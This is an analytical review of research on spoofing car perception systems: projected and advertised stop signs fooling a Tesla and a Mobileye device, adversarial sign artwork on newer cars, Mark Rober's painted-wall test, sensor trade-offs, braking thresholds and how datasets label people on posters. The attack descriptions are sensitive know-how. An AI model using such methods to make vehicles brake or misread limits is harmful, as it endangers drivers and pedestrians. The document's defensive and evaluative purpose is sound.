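Sources disagree about which system responded to a sign shown for only 125 ms. The project page of Nassi and colleagues says that a Tesla stopped for a sign that appeared in an advert for 125 ms. WIRED instead gives 125 ms for the Mobileye and 420 ms for the Tesla, and Moiseev, who reported on the researchers' conference talk, gives about 125 ms and about 400 ms. The 125 ms figure is therefore almost certainly for the Mobileye. In a separate experiment with that device, 100 ms was enough.

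### A stop sign in an advert on a screen

The team then placed a stop sign inside an advert, as on the billboard that Andy Weedman filmed in 2021. *Demo* (2021), by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, describes the test, which took place on a road at their university. The team used a 42-inch television in place of a digital billboard and played a McDonald's advert in which a stop sign appeared in the upper left corner for 500 ms. A Model X with Tesla's newer HW3 computer approached on Autopilot, detected the sign and stopped in the middle of the road.

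According to the paper, the sign occupied nine consecutive frames. Nine frames last 500 ms only if the video runs at 18 frames a second. At the projector's 24 frames a second, they would last 375 ms, which is below the duration at which the Tesla always detected a sign. The difference does not change the main result, but it means the timings may not be exact.

The position of the television is a more serious problem. The researchers write that they put it in the middle of the road, which could mean in the car's lane or halfway along the route. If it was in the lane, the car had a real obstacle to brake for. The dashboard displayed a stop sign, so the sign is still the more likely cause of the braking. The published descriptions do not include a run with the unaltered advert, which would have settled the question.

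WIRED reports that the researchers say the result would carry over to full-size digital billboards. Geometry gives this some support, because a sign 20 centimetres wide at 10 metres looks as large to the camera as one 2 metres wide at 100 metres. But the car's speed and the height and angle of the board would also differ.

### Colour, shape and surroundings

The Mobileye experiments changed one property of a sign at a time, so they give more evidence about which properties the software uses. In *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector* (2021), Nassi, Nassi and colleagues projected speed limit signs onto a white screen and drove the Renault towards it at about 25 km/h. In *bAdvertisement* (2022), Nassi, Shams and colleagues again found that the device accepted signs in the wrong colours, and added tests with a tree and a printed advert.

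| What the team changed | What the Mobileye did | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Accepted every colour scheme, including black and white | It did not need the usual colours |
| Outline | Rejected a speed limit in all seven wrong shapes, from a triangle to a star | It needed the right outline |
| Number | Gave no reading for 15 of 21 values, most of them not real limits, and misread five | It matched pictures to signs it knew |
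| Surface | Accepted signs projected onto leaves | It did not need a smooth sign face |
| Setting | Accepted numbers in an advert on the back of a car | It did not check whether the sign stood beside the road |

The device misread 69 as 60, 71 as 70, 88 as 80, and both 180 and 190 as 110. The software seems to have chosen a known sign that looked similar rather than rounding to the nearest ten, which would have turned 69 into 70 and 88 into 90. This fits the team's view that object detectors are essentially "feature matchers". The paper concludes that the device does not ignore incorrect speed limits, but in the paper's own results the device ignored most of them.

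A sign reader has good reason not to depend on colour, even though the colour result looks like a weakness. Real signs fade, and street lighting and headlights change how they look at night, so software that required a bright red ring would miss some real speed limits.

The tree result can also be interpreted in more than one way, and it is better evidence about the surface a sign appears on than about the sign's surroundings. The leaves were behind the whole sign and broke up its face, which a driver would notice at once. Nassi and colleagues conclude that the device ignores a sign's surroundings, but branches often grow around real signs, and software that rejected every sign next to leaves would miss some of them. Ars Technica's *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla’s Autopilot* (2020) makes the broader point that most of the team's projections would not fool a typical human driver.

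Of these experiments, the printed advert is the best test of whether setting matters and the closest to what drivers see on ordinary roads. The researchers attached a lottery advert, whose winning numbers resembled speed limit signs, to the back of a car to imitate an advert on a bus. They followed that car around a closed car park in the Renault. The Mobileye displayed a limit of 30 km/h in one demonstration and 50 km/h in another.

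The researchers had changed one of the numbers from 35 to 30 because the device does not recognise a limit of 35. The 50 was in the original advert, so an unmodified copy on a real bus might well have caused the second mistake. That mistake is also the more dangerous one if the true limit is 30, because a driver who trusted the display would speed up.

The advert's movement could have shown that it was not a real road sign. It stayed ahead of the car, like a speed limit sticker on the back of a lorry, whereas a car soon passes a real sign beside the road. The Mobileye either did not check for this or gave it too little weight.

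In another demonstration, the team projected a sign onto a building on a city street with a limit of 30 km/h, and the device displayed 90. Even a rough check against the type of road would have flagged that reading as suspicious.

The Mobileye tests also covered more conditions than the Tesla demonstrations. The team made 20 drives for every hour of the day to measure the effect of daylight. The device could accept projected signs at any hour, but did so most often in the evening and at night, probably because the projector's image fades in sunlight. It did not detect signs less than 16 centimetres across, and it recognised larger ones from roughly 5 to 16 metres away. These distances are short even for city driving, since a car at 50 km/h covers 16 metres in little more than a second.

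The team also measured how often seven research sign detectors accepted projected signs. The rates ranged from 81.2% to 99.7%, which shows that the problem was not limited to Tesla or Mobileye. The team used these rates as the starting point for GhostBusters, its filter for rejecting such images. However, the team used a research detector to find and crop the signs in its night-time recordings. If it measured the rates on those crops, it left out any projections that the detector missed, and the rates may be somewhat too high.

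### Replies from Mobileye and Tesla

Both companies rejected the first results, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Phantom Menace*. Mobileye told the researchers that there was "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw". Its system had detected an image of a street sign, and the company considered that good enough.

This is a defensible description of a detector's job, and resembles the argument that a detector is correct to mark a stop sign on a billboard. It is a weaker defence of the whole product, because a driver looks at the display to learn the road's speed limit and may instead see a number from a lottery advert. Mobileye could fairly reply that its device only informs the driver, who can ignore a strange reading. The same mistake would matter more in a car that adjusts its own speed.

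The researchers had switched on an experimental function for recognising stop signs, and Tesla said it could not comment on how a car would behave after someone had manually changed its internal configuration. That was a reasonable objection to the early stop sign results, but it doesn't explain why the car braked for a pedestrian. The objection also became much weaker in 2020, when Tesla released the stop sign feature that Weedman later used.

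In a later email quoted by WIRED, Tesla wrote that Autopilot is only for attentive drivers who are ready to take over. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, replied that people do not use it that way. Neither side disputes that the car made a mistake, but they disagree about who should catch it. An attentive driver could have cancelled the slowdown from 18 to 14 mph more easily than a hard stop like the L9's.

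The team attributes the mistakes to a "better safe than sorry" policy in which Tesla trusted the camera when the other sensors detected nothing. The researchers did not test cars with lidar, so the experiments cannot show whether such cars would have made the same mistakes.

### Tests on newer production cars

The Ben-Gurion experiments used one Tesla model and one Mobileye device, with hardware from 2020 or earlier. Later studies tested sign recognition in newer cars, and their results seem at first to conflict.

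Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the manufacturers, they say only that the four are among these five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. On the roof of a car park, they drove each car past stop signs and speed limit signs bearing patterns that make research detectors miss a real sign.

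The patterns worked in only 2 of 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern, both involving stop signs and the same car. That is a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original studies' tests on research models the patterns had not been designed for. Each combination had only three runs, at 5 mph, but all three always gave the same result.

These patterns were meant to hide real signs, so the study measured false negatives, and its results do not show that production cars resist laboratory tricks in general. A car that is good at detecting a partly disguised stop sign may also be good at detecting a picture of one on a poster. The cars also recognised every unaltered sign on the car park roof. The researchers had just put those signs there, so no map could have listed them, and the cars did not reject them for that reason.

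Wang and colleagues also found that some cars keep a sign in memory after it disappears, which makes false signs more likely to have an effect. They showed a sign to each stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, and waited up to a minute before driving past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location, whereas many tracking systems drop an object within about three seconds.

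This kind of memory makes real signs harder to hide and false signs easier to create. Suppose a car has *m* independent opportunities to detect a sign as it approaches, and a misleading picture or pattern works on each with probability *p*. It must work every time to hide a real sign, which has probability *p*<sup>*m*</sup>, but only needs to work at least once to make a false sign appear, which has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>. If *p* is 50% and there are five opportunities, the real sign is hidden about 3% of the time and the false sign appears about 97% of the time.

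The calculation assumes that the opportunities are independent. This is doubtful for a photograph, which may look much the same to the camera throughout the approach, so the true gap could be much smaller. The direction of the effect is still clear. Remembering a sign helps when a lorry briefly blocks the view, but it also means that a mistake lasting only a second can keep affecting the car afterwards.

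Two tests of false signs on production cars gave quite different results from the 6.67%. In one, researchers showed 11 printed pictures from ordinary image generators to the cameras of a Tesla Model 3, and its display showed a stop sign for eight of them. The pictures had unusual features, such as the wrong colour or shape, but had not been tailored to Tesla's software. They worked less reliably when the distance changed, so the result is weak evidence of how a car would respond at normal speed.

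Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested cars from two leading brands with printed artwork. They drove past each picture ten times on a sunny afternoon, with the picture either in front of the car or to the side, and moved the car away between runs so that it would not keep the sign in memory. Across all runs, the cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" sign 97% of the time.

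Software designed this artwork to trigger sign detectors, so the 97% is not an estimate for normal adverts. In a survey of 121 people, only 21% identified the artwork as the sign in question, compared with 90% for a real one. By contrast, people recognise a photograph of a stop sign on a safety poster as easily as the software does, but they understand that it does not apply to them.

Ma and colleagues also tested artwork based on a stop sign on people and research detectors. When they left out the lettering, only 19% of people recognised the sign, but the detectors still reported a stop sign in 82% of images. When they left out the usual colour, the detectors reported one in 69%. Colour therefore had some influence on these detectors, whereas the older Mobileye device accepted every colour the team tried.

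These later studies recorded what the cars displayed, not whether they braked. Ma and colleagues tested braking only in a simulator, which did not use the production cars' driving software. The simulated car stopped for the artwork in all ten runs. The three studies also used only signs. The controlled evidence that a commercial car can mistake a picture of a person or vehicle for a real one still comes from the older Tesla, which slowed for a projected pedestrian and displayed a projected car as real.

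## Comparing sensors, and deciding when to brake

The Ben-Gurion team tested no cars with lidar, but a popular video from March 2025, *Can You Fool A Self Driving Car?*, compared a car with lidar to a camera-only car. Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer who makes science videos, put a wall across a road and disguised it with a picture of the road continuing into the distance (Rober, 2025).

### Cars against a painted wall

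The wall was foamboard covered with a photograph printed on fabric, according to the motoring publisher Hagerty. Popular Science's *Man tests if Tesla on Autopilot will slam through foam wall* describes a Tesla Model Y on Autopilot going through it at 40 mph. A Lexus prototype with lidar made by Luminar slowed to a stop in front of it.

Rober also tested both cars with a child-sized mannequin. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot drives into Wile E Coyote fake road wall* (2025) reports that the Tesla stopped when the mannequin stood still, when it moved and when bright lights shone at the car, but not in fog or very heavy artificial rain. The Lexus also stopped in the fog and rain. Since the Tesla could detect an ordinary obstacle in clear air, it probably missed the wall because of the picture.

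Kyle Paul, a Tesla owner, repeated the wall test with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system. He compared older cars with Tesla's Hardware 3 computer (HW3) to newer ones with Hardware 4 (HW4). *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla's FSD With A Fake Wall* (Dnistran, 2025) describes his first test, and *Man does his own Looney Tunes-style wall experiment with Tesla's autopilot* (Thompson, 2025) describes another.

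| Test | Car | Software | Speed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rober | Tesla Model Y | Autopilot | 40 mph | Went through the wall |
| Rober | Lexus prototype with lidar | Not named | Not stated | Stopped |
| Paul, first test | 2022 Model Y, HW3 | FSD 12.5.4.2 | About 40 mph | Driver had to brake in every run |
| Paul, first test | Cybertruck, HW4 | FSD 13.2.8 | Not stated | Stopped in every run |
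| Paul, further test | 2024 Model Y, HW4 | FSD 13 | Not stated | Stopped repeatedly |
| Paul, further test | 2022 Model Y, HW3 | FSD 12.6.1 | Not stated | Missed the wall three times and went through it on the third |

Many viewers accused Rober of faking his result. Hawkins (2025) reviews their objections in *Mark Rober’s Tesla video was more than a little weird*, including that the Tesla's display lacked the usual Autopilot graphics at the moment of the crash. Rober then released uncut footage, which shows that Autopilot was on a few seconds before impact but was off a split second before it.

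Autopilot's late switch-off does not explain the crash. A car at 40 mph covers 18 metres in a second and needs about 20 metres to stop, even if it brakes hard at 8 metres per second squared. So even if Autopilot had switched off a full second before impact, the car would have been too close to stop. NHTSA had found the same pattern in 16 earlier crashes into stationary emergency vehicles, where Autopilot switched off less than a second before the first impact.

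Another objection was that Rober should have used FSD, because Autopilot is older and simpler. Hawkins replied that both rely on the same cameras. Paul's results partly support each side, since FSD missed the wall on HW3 cars but stopped for it on HW4 cars.

Viewers also noticed that Rober switched Autopilot on at 39 mph in the published video but at 42 mph in the uncut footage. Hawkins infers that Rober filmed several takes, which Hawkins considers normal for a YouTube video. But this makes the result harder to interpret, because the Tesla may have stopped in takes that Rober didn't publish.

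Luminar's role also raised suspicions. The company lent Rober the Lexus and promoted the video on its website before removing it. Rober says in the video description that he received no compensation, but Luminar still had a commercial interest in the result. The cars differed in more than their sensors. Singh, in *New 'Wile E. Coyote' Wall Video*, says the Lexus ran "some sort of basic autonomy or safety software". The test therefore compares two complete systems and cannot show how much lidar would add to an otherwise identical Tesla.

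### What a handful of runs can establish

As with the single run at the projected pedestrian, we can't tell much from one crash about how often a car would fail to stop for the wall. MotorBiscuit describes two runs for each car in Paul's first test. At 95% confidence, two failures in two runs are compatible with any failure rate above about 22%, and two stops with any rate below about 78%. A tester would need 59 stops in a row to show, at the same confidence, that the rate is below 5%.

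The evidence that the old and new cars differ is stronger than the evidence for either group's stopping rate. In the runs that the reports describe individually, HW3 cars using FSD failed to stop all five times, and the Cybertruck stopped both times. If the hardware and software made no difference, randomly shuffling these seven results would assign both stops to the Cybertruck one time in 21. The 2024 Model Y's repeated stops make chance an even less likely explanation, although runs at the same wall are not fully independent.

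Lighting could explain part of the difference in the first test, an objection that Hagerty's *Never Stop Driving #137* mentions. The Cybertruck ran in the evening, when a wall printed in daylight colours may have stood out from its surroundings. The further test deals with two other objections, because both cars were Model Ys and the older one ran a later version of its software. But the HW4 car still had a different computer, sharper cameras and different software. Singh thinks the cameras may have mattered, since FSD 13 can process their images at full resolution, but says the cause is unclear.

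Paul's older car did eventually detect the wall. In Tangermann's *Someone Else Tested Whether a Tesla Will Really Crash Into a Wall*, Paul says the car was almost touching it by then. According to Carscoops, Rober suggested that the ultrasonic parking sensors detected the wall at that point. If so, the cameras may not have contributed.

The HW4 results show that a car can stop for a painted wall without lidar, but older cars can still miss real obstacles, even after updates. Electrek reported in August 2026 that an HW3 Tesla drove over a log at 32 mph on a wet, foggy road without braking. The car was running FSD v14.1 Lite, a compressed version of the HW4 software.

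### What a flat picture looks like to each sensor

Cameras record what a picture shows, while lidar and radar do not. Comparing two camera views can also reveal the surface the picture is on, as can motion parallax, which is how the image changes as the car moves.

| Sensor | Van on an overhead billboard | Person on the side of a bus | Road painted on a wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cameras | One surface, above the road | One surface, at the bus | One upright surface where the road should recede |
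| Moving camera | The van moves with the rest of the board | The person moves with the bus | The whole road expands like a flat poster |
| Radar | A stationary echo, much like one from a bridge | A strong echo from the bus | An echo from brick, but little from foam |
| Lidar | Points well above the lane | Flat, upright points where the person seems to be | Upright points across the lane |

With two cameras, a point at distance *Z* shifts between the views by *d* = *fB*/*Z* pixels, where *f* is the focal length in pixels and *B* is the gap between the cameras. If *f* is 1,000 pixels, as in the earlier examples, and *B* is 30 centimetres, the side of a bus 20 metres away shifts by 15 pixels. A real person standing a metre in front of it shifts by 15.8 pixels, so careful matching may reveal the gap. But the person's nose, if it is 10 centimetres closer than an ear, shifts by less than a tenth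 of a pixel more than the ear does. At this distance, two cameras can separate a person from the bus more easily than they can tell a rounded body from a flat one.

The painted wall gives a larger signal. If it is 60 metres away, its surface shifts by 5 pixels, whereas a real patch of road 120 metres away would shift by 2.5.

A single moving camera can also detect the wall. Suppose the picture on it includes a lane marking that seems to be 120 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right. When the car is 60 metres from the wall, the printed marking is only 1.5 metres to the right, but it appears where a real one would, 25 pixels right of centre. After the car drives 30 metres closer, the printed marking appears 50 pixels right of centre, while a real one would appear only 33 pixels right.

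At 40 mph that takes 1.7 seconds and leaves 30 metres, enough for a hard stop. The discrepancy is under 3 pixels after the first 10 metres, so sharper cameras should help. This may be how the HW4 cars detected the wall, but Paul's tests don't show which cues the software used.

A bus complicates this method because it may be moving too. A person pictured in an advert stays in the same place between the bus's windows and wheels, and their legs never move, while a pedestrian walking past changes position relative to the bus. If a real person stands still beside a parked bus, the software has to rely mainly on the small gap between the person and the bus.

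Radar measures an object's distance, and its closing speed from the change in frequency of the returning radio waves. It distinguishes directions less finely than a camera does. At 20 metres, a radar that can distinguish directions two degrees apart cannot separate objects less than 0.7 metres apart sideways by direction alone. The strong echo from a bus can therefore mask a weaker one from a person beside it.

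Tangermann is right that lidar can easily tell a road from a wall that only looks like one. Tangermann says the same of radar, but radar might not have detected Rober's wall, because foam is mostly air and reflects radio waves weakly. Paul's wall would have been easier for radar to detect, because he used a truck to hold it up.

Lidar gives the most direct evidence of shape, but the evidence weakens with distance. A lidar with beams 0.2 degrees apart puts points 7 centimetres apart at 20 metres, so roughly 175 land on an adult. If the distance errors are only a few centimetres, that is enough to tell a body from the flat side of a bus. At 80 metres the same lidar puts about 12 points on the adult, too few to judge confidently.

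Real recordings have the same limitation. *Reducing the False Positive Rate Using Bayesian Inference in Autonomous Driving Perception* (Melotti, Bastos and colleagues, 2023) used a public driving dataset in which one example pedestrian had 364 lidar points. Some objects visible in the camera images were too far away for the lidar to record.

### Why the bus advert is hard

The person in the advert passes the simple lidar check that Buerkle and colleagues propose, because the bus has a solid surface where the person seems to be. Their monitor divides the ground around the car into cells and estimates how likely each one is to contain an obstacle. It then takes the highest probability among the cells in the area where the main system has placed an object, plus a safety margin. It marks the object as false only if that probability is low, so one cell that contains part of the bus is enough for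 the person in the advert to pass.

Life-size adverts are the worst case if the main system estimates distance from apparent size. The system would place a life-size printed person exactly at the side of the bus, where the monitor would not reject the detection. It would place a person printed at twice life size halfway between the car and the bus, on empty road, so the monitor would reject that detection. This follows from the monitor's rule, but Buerkle and colleagues did not test it. Their experiments used position and speed errors added in a simulator.

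A stricter monitor would also compare the shape of the lidar points with that of a human body. It would have to avoid classifying real people as pictures when they are partly hidden, far away or leaning against the bus, because failing to brake for a person is much worse than stopping needlessly.

### Recent results from complete systems

Tesla's *Article 39*, which supports an application for European approval, gives large-scale figures for the company's camera-only approach. It compares FSD with people driving Teslas that have active safety features. With FSD, automatic emergency braking activated 74 to 84% less often, and major collisions were 40 to 69% less frequent, depending on the type of road.

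These figures suggest that supervised camera-only driving can work well in ordinary traffic. But drivers choose when to use FSD, and Tesla acknowledges that it could not adjust the fleet figures for weather, traffic density or time of day. The drivers also remained responsible and could prevent crashes that the software would have caused.

The figures also don't measure phantom braking. If FSD slows for an advert with its ordinary braking, emergency braking may never activate. Tesla also reports 793,000 miles of engineering tests in eight European countries without a collision caused by FSD's performance. Even if every mile carried the same risk, the true rate could be as high as one collision per 265,000 miles.

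The comparison is with human drivers, so it cannot show whether lidar would make the same car safer. That would require comparing two fleets with similar software and routes, one with lidar and one without, which is far more than the wall tests did.

Adding a sensor does not remove classification mistakes. Melotti and colleagues tested separate networks for camera images and lidar points. They warn that such networks tend to give overconfident scores, often close to 0 or 1, which are not true probabilities. They replaced the usual final scoring step with one based on each class's score distribution in the training data. This lowered the false positive rate without retraining the networks. The experiment used crops of cars, cyclists and pedestrians, so it does not show how the method would handle an advert.

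### Why a car may brake for something it doubts

Braking may still be right when there is evidence that what looks like a person is only a picture. The decision depends on how likely the person is to be real, and on how bad it would be to brake for a picture or fail to brake for a real person.

Let *p* be the probability that the object is real. *L*<sub>brake</sub> is the loss from a needless stop, including delay, discomfort and danger from behind. *L*<sub>hit</sub> is the loss from a collision with the object. To keep the calculation simple, assume that braking always prevents this collision and that a necessary stop costs nothing. Braking then has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*<sub>brake</sub>, and driving on has an expected loss of *pL*<sub>hit</sub>. Braking is better when

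*pL*<sub>hit</sub> > (1 − *p*)*L*<sub>brake</sub>,

which rearranges to

*p* > *L*<sub>brake</sub> / (*L*<sub>hit</sub> + *L*<sub>brake</sub>).

If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The car should then brake even if the object is 99% likely to be a picture. If a necessary stop is as bad as a needless one, the threshold becomes *L*<sub>brake</sub>/*L*<sub>hit</sub>, which is almost the same.

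Suppose the camera gives odds of 9 to 1 that the shape on the bus is a person, a probability of 90%. The lidar then records a flat surface, which is 100 times as likely if the shape is a picture as if it is a real person. The odds fall to 0.09 to 1, and the probability to 0.09/1.09, or about 8%. A picture is now the more likely explanation, but 8% is still about 80 times the threshold, so the car brakes.

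The lidar evidence would have to cut the odds by a factor of 9,000 to bring the probability down to the threshold. Two independent clues that each cut the odds a hundredfold would be just enough. A flat shape and legs that never move might be two such clues, but they are not independent if distance or rain makes both unreliable. A monitor that checks only for a solid object hardly changes the odds, because a person and the side of a bus are both solid.

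The calculation also depends on whether the camera's odds are right. A detector score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 only if nine in ten such detections are real. That may be true for people on pavements but quite wrong for pictures of people on the sides of buses, even without the overconfidence that Melotti and colleagues describe.

This reasoning explains the "better safe than sorry" policy that, according to the Ben-Gurion researchers, led the Tesla to respond to their projected pedestrian. It is also one reason extra sensors do not automatically prevent needless stops. Each sensor can miss a real person, so designers may reasonably let one trigger braking even when another disagrees.

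The failure at the painted wall was different. With a threshold this low, a car should slow down even when its software calculates only a small chance of a wall ahead. Paul's HW3 car came within a short distance of the wall without braking, so its software probably put that chance near zero. Making the software more cautious about uncertain objects would help little unless it could also detect that the scene was uncertain.

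In *Driving Through Ghosts*, Bühler, Gaidon and colleagues (2020) added false objects to the information that a simulated car used for planning. When the car treated every detection as real, it had no collisions, but its average speed fell from 4.2 to 3.2 metres per second and its ride became jerkier. Ignoring low-confidence detections restored most of the speed, and a planner trained to take confidence into account restored all of it. Both methods had a collision rate of 5%.

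The cautious car had a better collision record than the planner that Bühler and colleagues present as a safe way to ignore false objects. Their false objects had lower confidence scores on average than real ones and typically lasted two or three frames. A sharp photograph on a bus can produce a high score for several seconds, so this planner might brake for it anyway. They say they do not address unusual cases in which confidence no longer indicates the likelihood of error.

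### A car behind, and the option of slowing early

A needless stop is more dangerous when another car is following, as the Li Auto crash in Hubei showed. Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to a needless stop on an empty road, 200 to a rear-end crash and 1,000 to hitting a person. The expected loss from braking is then 1 plus 200 times the chance of a rear-end crash.

| Traffic behind | Chance of a rear-end crash | Loss from a needless stop | Threshold for braking | Response to an 8% chance of a person |
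|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 | 0.1% | Brake |
| A car at a moderate distance | 5% | 11 | 1.1% | Brake |
| A car very close | 50% | 101 | 9.2% | Do not make a hard stop |

The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the same picture can justify different responses. To use this reasoning, a car has to measure the gap behind it as well as monitor the road ahead. Tesla says FSD's eight cameras cover all directions, so such a system could in principle measure that gap.

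An attentive driver also changes the calculation. If the driver would prevent 90% of the collisions that the software misses, the expected loss from not braking falls from 1,000 to 100, and the threshold for braking on an empty road rises to about 1%. A maker can therefore justify a less cautious setting for a supervised system than for a robotaxi, provided that drivers pay attention.

According to the last row of the table, the car should drive on despite an 8% chance of hitting someone, which is uncomfortable. But the car rarely has to choose between braking hard and doing nothing. It can slow gently while its sensors collect more evidence.

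Suppose a car at 50 km/h detects something that may be a person 60 metres ahead. If it keeps its speed, it can wait about 3.5 seconds before it has to brake hard. If it slows at 2 metres per second squared for two seconds, its speed falls to 36 km/h and it has about 5 seconds in total to decide. As the car gets closer, its lidar puts more points on the object, and a real pedestrian may move. If the object is a person and the car doesn't brake any further, it will hit them with about half its original kinetic energy.

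Gentle slowing is also easier on the driver behind. If that driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the gap between the cars shrinks by about 4 metres. If the first car instead brakes hard to a stop from 50 km/h and the second brakes equally hard after the same delay, the gap shrinks by 21 metres.

Early slowing works only if the system detects the object far enough away. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van 15 metres ahead leaves no time for it, since a hard stop from 50 km/h takes 12 metres. In a city where many buses carry pictures of people, early slowing could also delay the traffic behind the car many times a day, so better recognition of adverts would still help.

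## How training data label pictures of people and signs

Whether a detector learns to recognise an advert depends largely on how its training data label the person printed on it. Instructions for annotators treat printed people in several incompatible ways, and they contain much less about stop signs on posters.

### What annotators do with a person on a poster

The instructions for labelling the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of driving recordings, tell annotators not to label mannequins, statues, billboards, posters or reflections of people (reproduced in Vats, Rathee and Davis, 2025, *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement*). A poster therefore counts as background. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) proposes a format for such instructions, and its example has a similar effect because it defines a pedestrian as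 "any live person on foot".

Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017) asked annotators of *CityPersons*, a set of 5,000 street images mostly from German cities, to search each image for "fake humans", including people on posters, and mark them as ignore regions. Both training and scoring leave these regions out. Annotators for *WiderPerson* (2019) marked posters, reflections, mannequins and statues the same way. *CrowdHuman* (2018) gives human-like objects such as statues their own label, but scoring still ignores them.

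*The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) describes images recorded on drives through 31 cities in 12 European countries. Annotators put large posters and reflections in shop windows into a separate class. In Open Images, a collection of general photographs, annotators give a depiction the same class as the real object and add a tag. For example, they draw a box around a marble bust, label it a person and tick "depiction". According to *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018), 5.45% of the training boxes for all kinds of objects have this tag.

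Other datasets have no way to record whether an object is real or depicted. The 23 classes in *nuScenes* (2020), a driving dataset with camera, radar and lidar data, include adults, children, construction workers and police officers, but no depictions. COCO, a widely used set of everyday photographs, has a flag for crowds but not for depictions. If an annotator boxes a person on a poster, that box is labeled the same way as one around a real person.

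### How a label changes the training loss

Training reduces the loss, which measures the gap between the detector's output and the labels. Let *p* be the detector's score for "person" in a box around a poster. A standard loss is −ln *p* if the label is "person" and −ln(1 − *p*) if the box counts as background. An ignored box adds nothing to the loss. The table shows what happens in each case when *p* is 0.9.

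| Label for the poster | Example | Loss | Effect on the "person" score | If the detector reports a person in a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Open Images, if the user disregards the tag | 0.11 | Raises it slightly | Correct |
| Background | Waymo Open Dataset | 2.30 | Lowers it sharply | False positive |
| Ignore region | CityPersons | 0 | None | Not counted |
| Separate class | EuroCity Persons, if training uses the class | 2.30 or more | Lowers it sharply | False positive, unless the scorer chooses to ignore it |

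A detector learns from thousands of real people that a certain outline means "person". If training ignores posters, the detector is never corrected when it labels the same outline in an advert as a person.

Ignore regions are useful where an image is so blurred or crowded that annotators can't tell who is there. Treating those patches as background would teach the detector to reject real people. Zhang and colleagues cut the miss rate on an older dataset by 1.33 percentage points when they excluded such patches from training. But this reason doesn't apply to a large poster of a fashion model, because annotators can tell that it is a picture.

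Background labels also correct the detector less reliably than the table suggests. Faster R-CNN, a widely used two-stage detector, trains on a small sample of the possible boxes in each image, which may not include the poster. Some training methods pick the boxes with the highest loss. They would repeatedly select a poster that the detector confidently mistakes for a person, but also any real person the annotators missed. When the EuroCity researchers deleted a quarter of the person labels, the miss rate of another detector, R-FCN, rose by 3.0 points with this kind of selection and by 1.7 without it.

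The more basic limit is whether the detector can find a difference to learn. Suppose that the training data contain *r* real people and *d* printed ones, all labelled correctly, and that the detector has no feature that separates the two groups. It has to give every one of them the same score *p*, and the total loss is

−*r* ln *p* − *d* ln(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *p* = *r*/(*r* + *d*). *WiderPerson* has 386,353 people and 13,433 ignore regions. If each region held one fake person and training treated it as background, the best common score would be about 0.97. The detector would go on reporting nearly every poster. Adding posters until they matched the real people in number would bring the score down to 0.5, for the real people as well.

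Labelling posters in the training data helps a detector tell pictured people from real ones only if it can use some visible clue, such as the edge of the advert or feet that end above the road. Without such a clue, the detector can only lower its confidence scores for pictured people by lowering them for real people too.

Labelling pictures as people makes detectors worse. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* describes a test in which researchers added a partly trained detector's 11,000 highest-scoring false detections to the training labels as pedestrians. The average miss rate of a Faster R-CNN rose from 9.4% to 12.7%. Adding randomly placed boxes, even twice as many, made no difference. The harmful labels were on things that resembled people, but the paper doesn't report how many were posters.

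### What the test score hides

How a detector is scored is decided separately from how it is trained. Zhang and colleagues write that, under the CityPersons rules, detections in ignore regions are "not counted as mistakes". A detector that reports a person on every bus advert gets the same score as one that reports none, so the test gives a developer no reason to prefer the second.

The EuroCity researchers count these detections as errors because of the detector's purpose, and note that anyone who prefers a more lenient score can easily ignore them. The choice can change the miss rate as well as the number of false positives. Researchers usually compare pedestrian detectors at a fixed number of false positives per image. Suppose the limit is 0.01, or 10 in 1,000 images, and a detector's 12 most confident mistakes are all posters. Under strict scoring, the confidence threshold must be high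 enough to exclude at least two of the posters, and any real person who scores below it counts as missed. Under lenient scoring, the posters don't count, so the threshold can fall until ten other mistakes appear.

A newer proposal could also understate the problem. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) sorts false positives by how much they would disrupt driving. It treats those close to real pedestrians as less disruptive than "ghost" detections, which it describes as random and unrelated to pedestrians. Detecting a poster on an empty street as a pedestrian would count as a ghost, but the error would hardly be random, since the detector may repeat it in every frame. If the same poster were on a bus shelter with passengers waiting in front of it, the false positive could count as only a location error, which may be reasonable if the car has to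 slow for the passengers anyway.

### Measured errors on posters and reflections

The best measurement comes from *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, which trained four types of detector and examined the mistakes of one, a Faster R-CNN. It tested this detector on daytime images of pedestrians who were more than 40 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed. At 0.3 false positives per image, clothes, depictions and reflections were among the main things the detector mistook for real pedestrians.

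As the researchers raised the threshold, the detector produced fewer false positives overall, but depictions and reflections made up a growing share of those that remained. This is consistent with posters receiving high scores, and it confirms that raising the threshold is a poor way to remove them. Errors of location, such as two boxes on one pedestrian, fell from about 60% of false positives at the loosest setting to about 40% at the strictest. The rest included other background objects as well as depictions and reflections, so depictions and reflections accounted for at most about 60% even at the strictest setting.

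The share of a detector's mistakes that involve posters doesn't establish how often it misreads posters. If 20 of its 100 mistakes are posters, it may have misread most of the 25 posters it passed, or 1% of 2,000. Estimating the rate would require dividing the number of posters falsely detected by the number in the test images, which is possible with EuroCity's separate class. That class also includes reflections, and the detectors date from 2018.

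Nassi and colleagues show two other detectors marking people in adverts as pedestrians, one on a billboard and the other on a bus. These are single photographs, so they prove that the mistake happens but can't be used to estimate how often.

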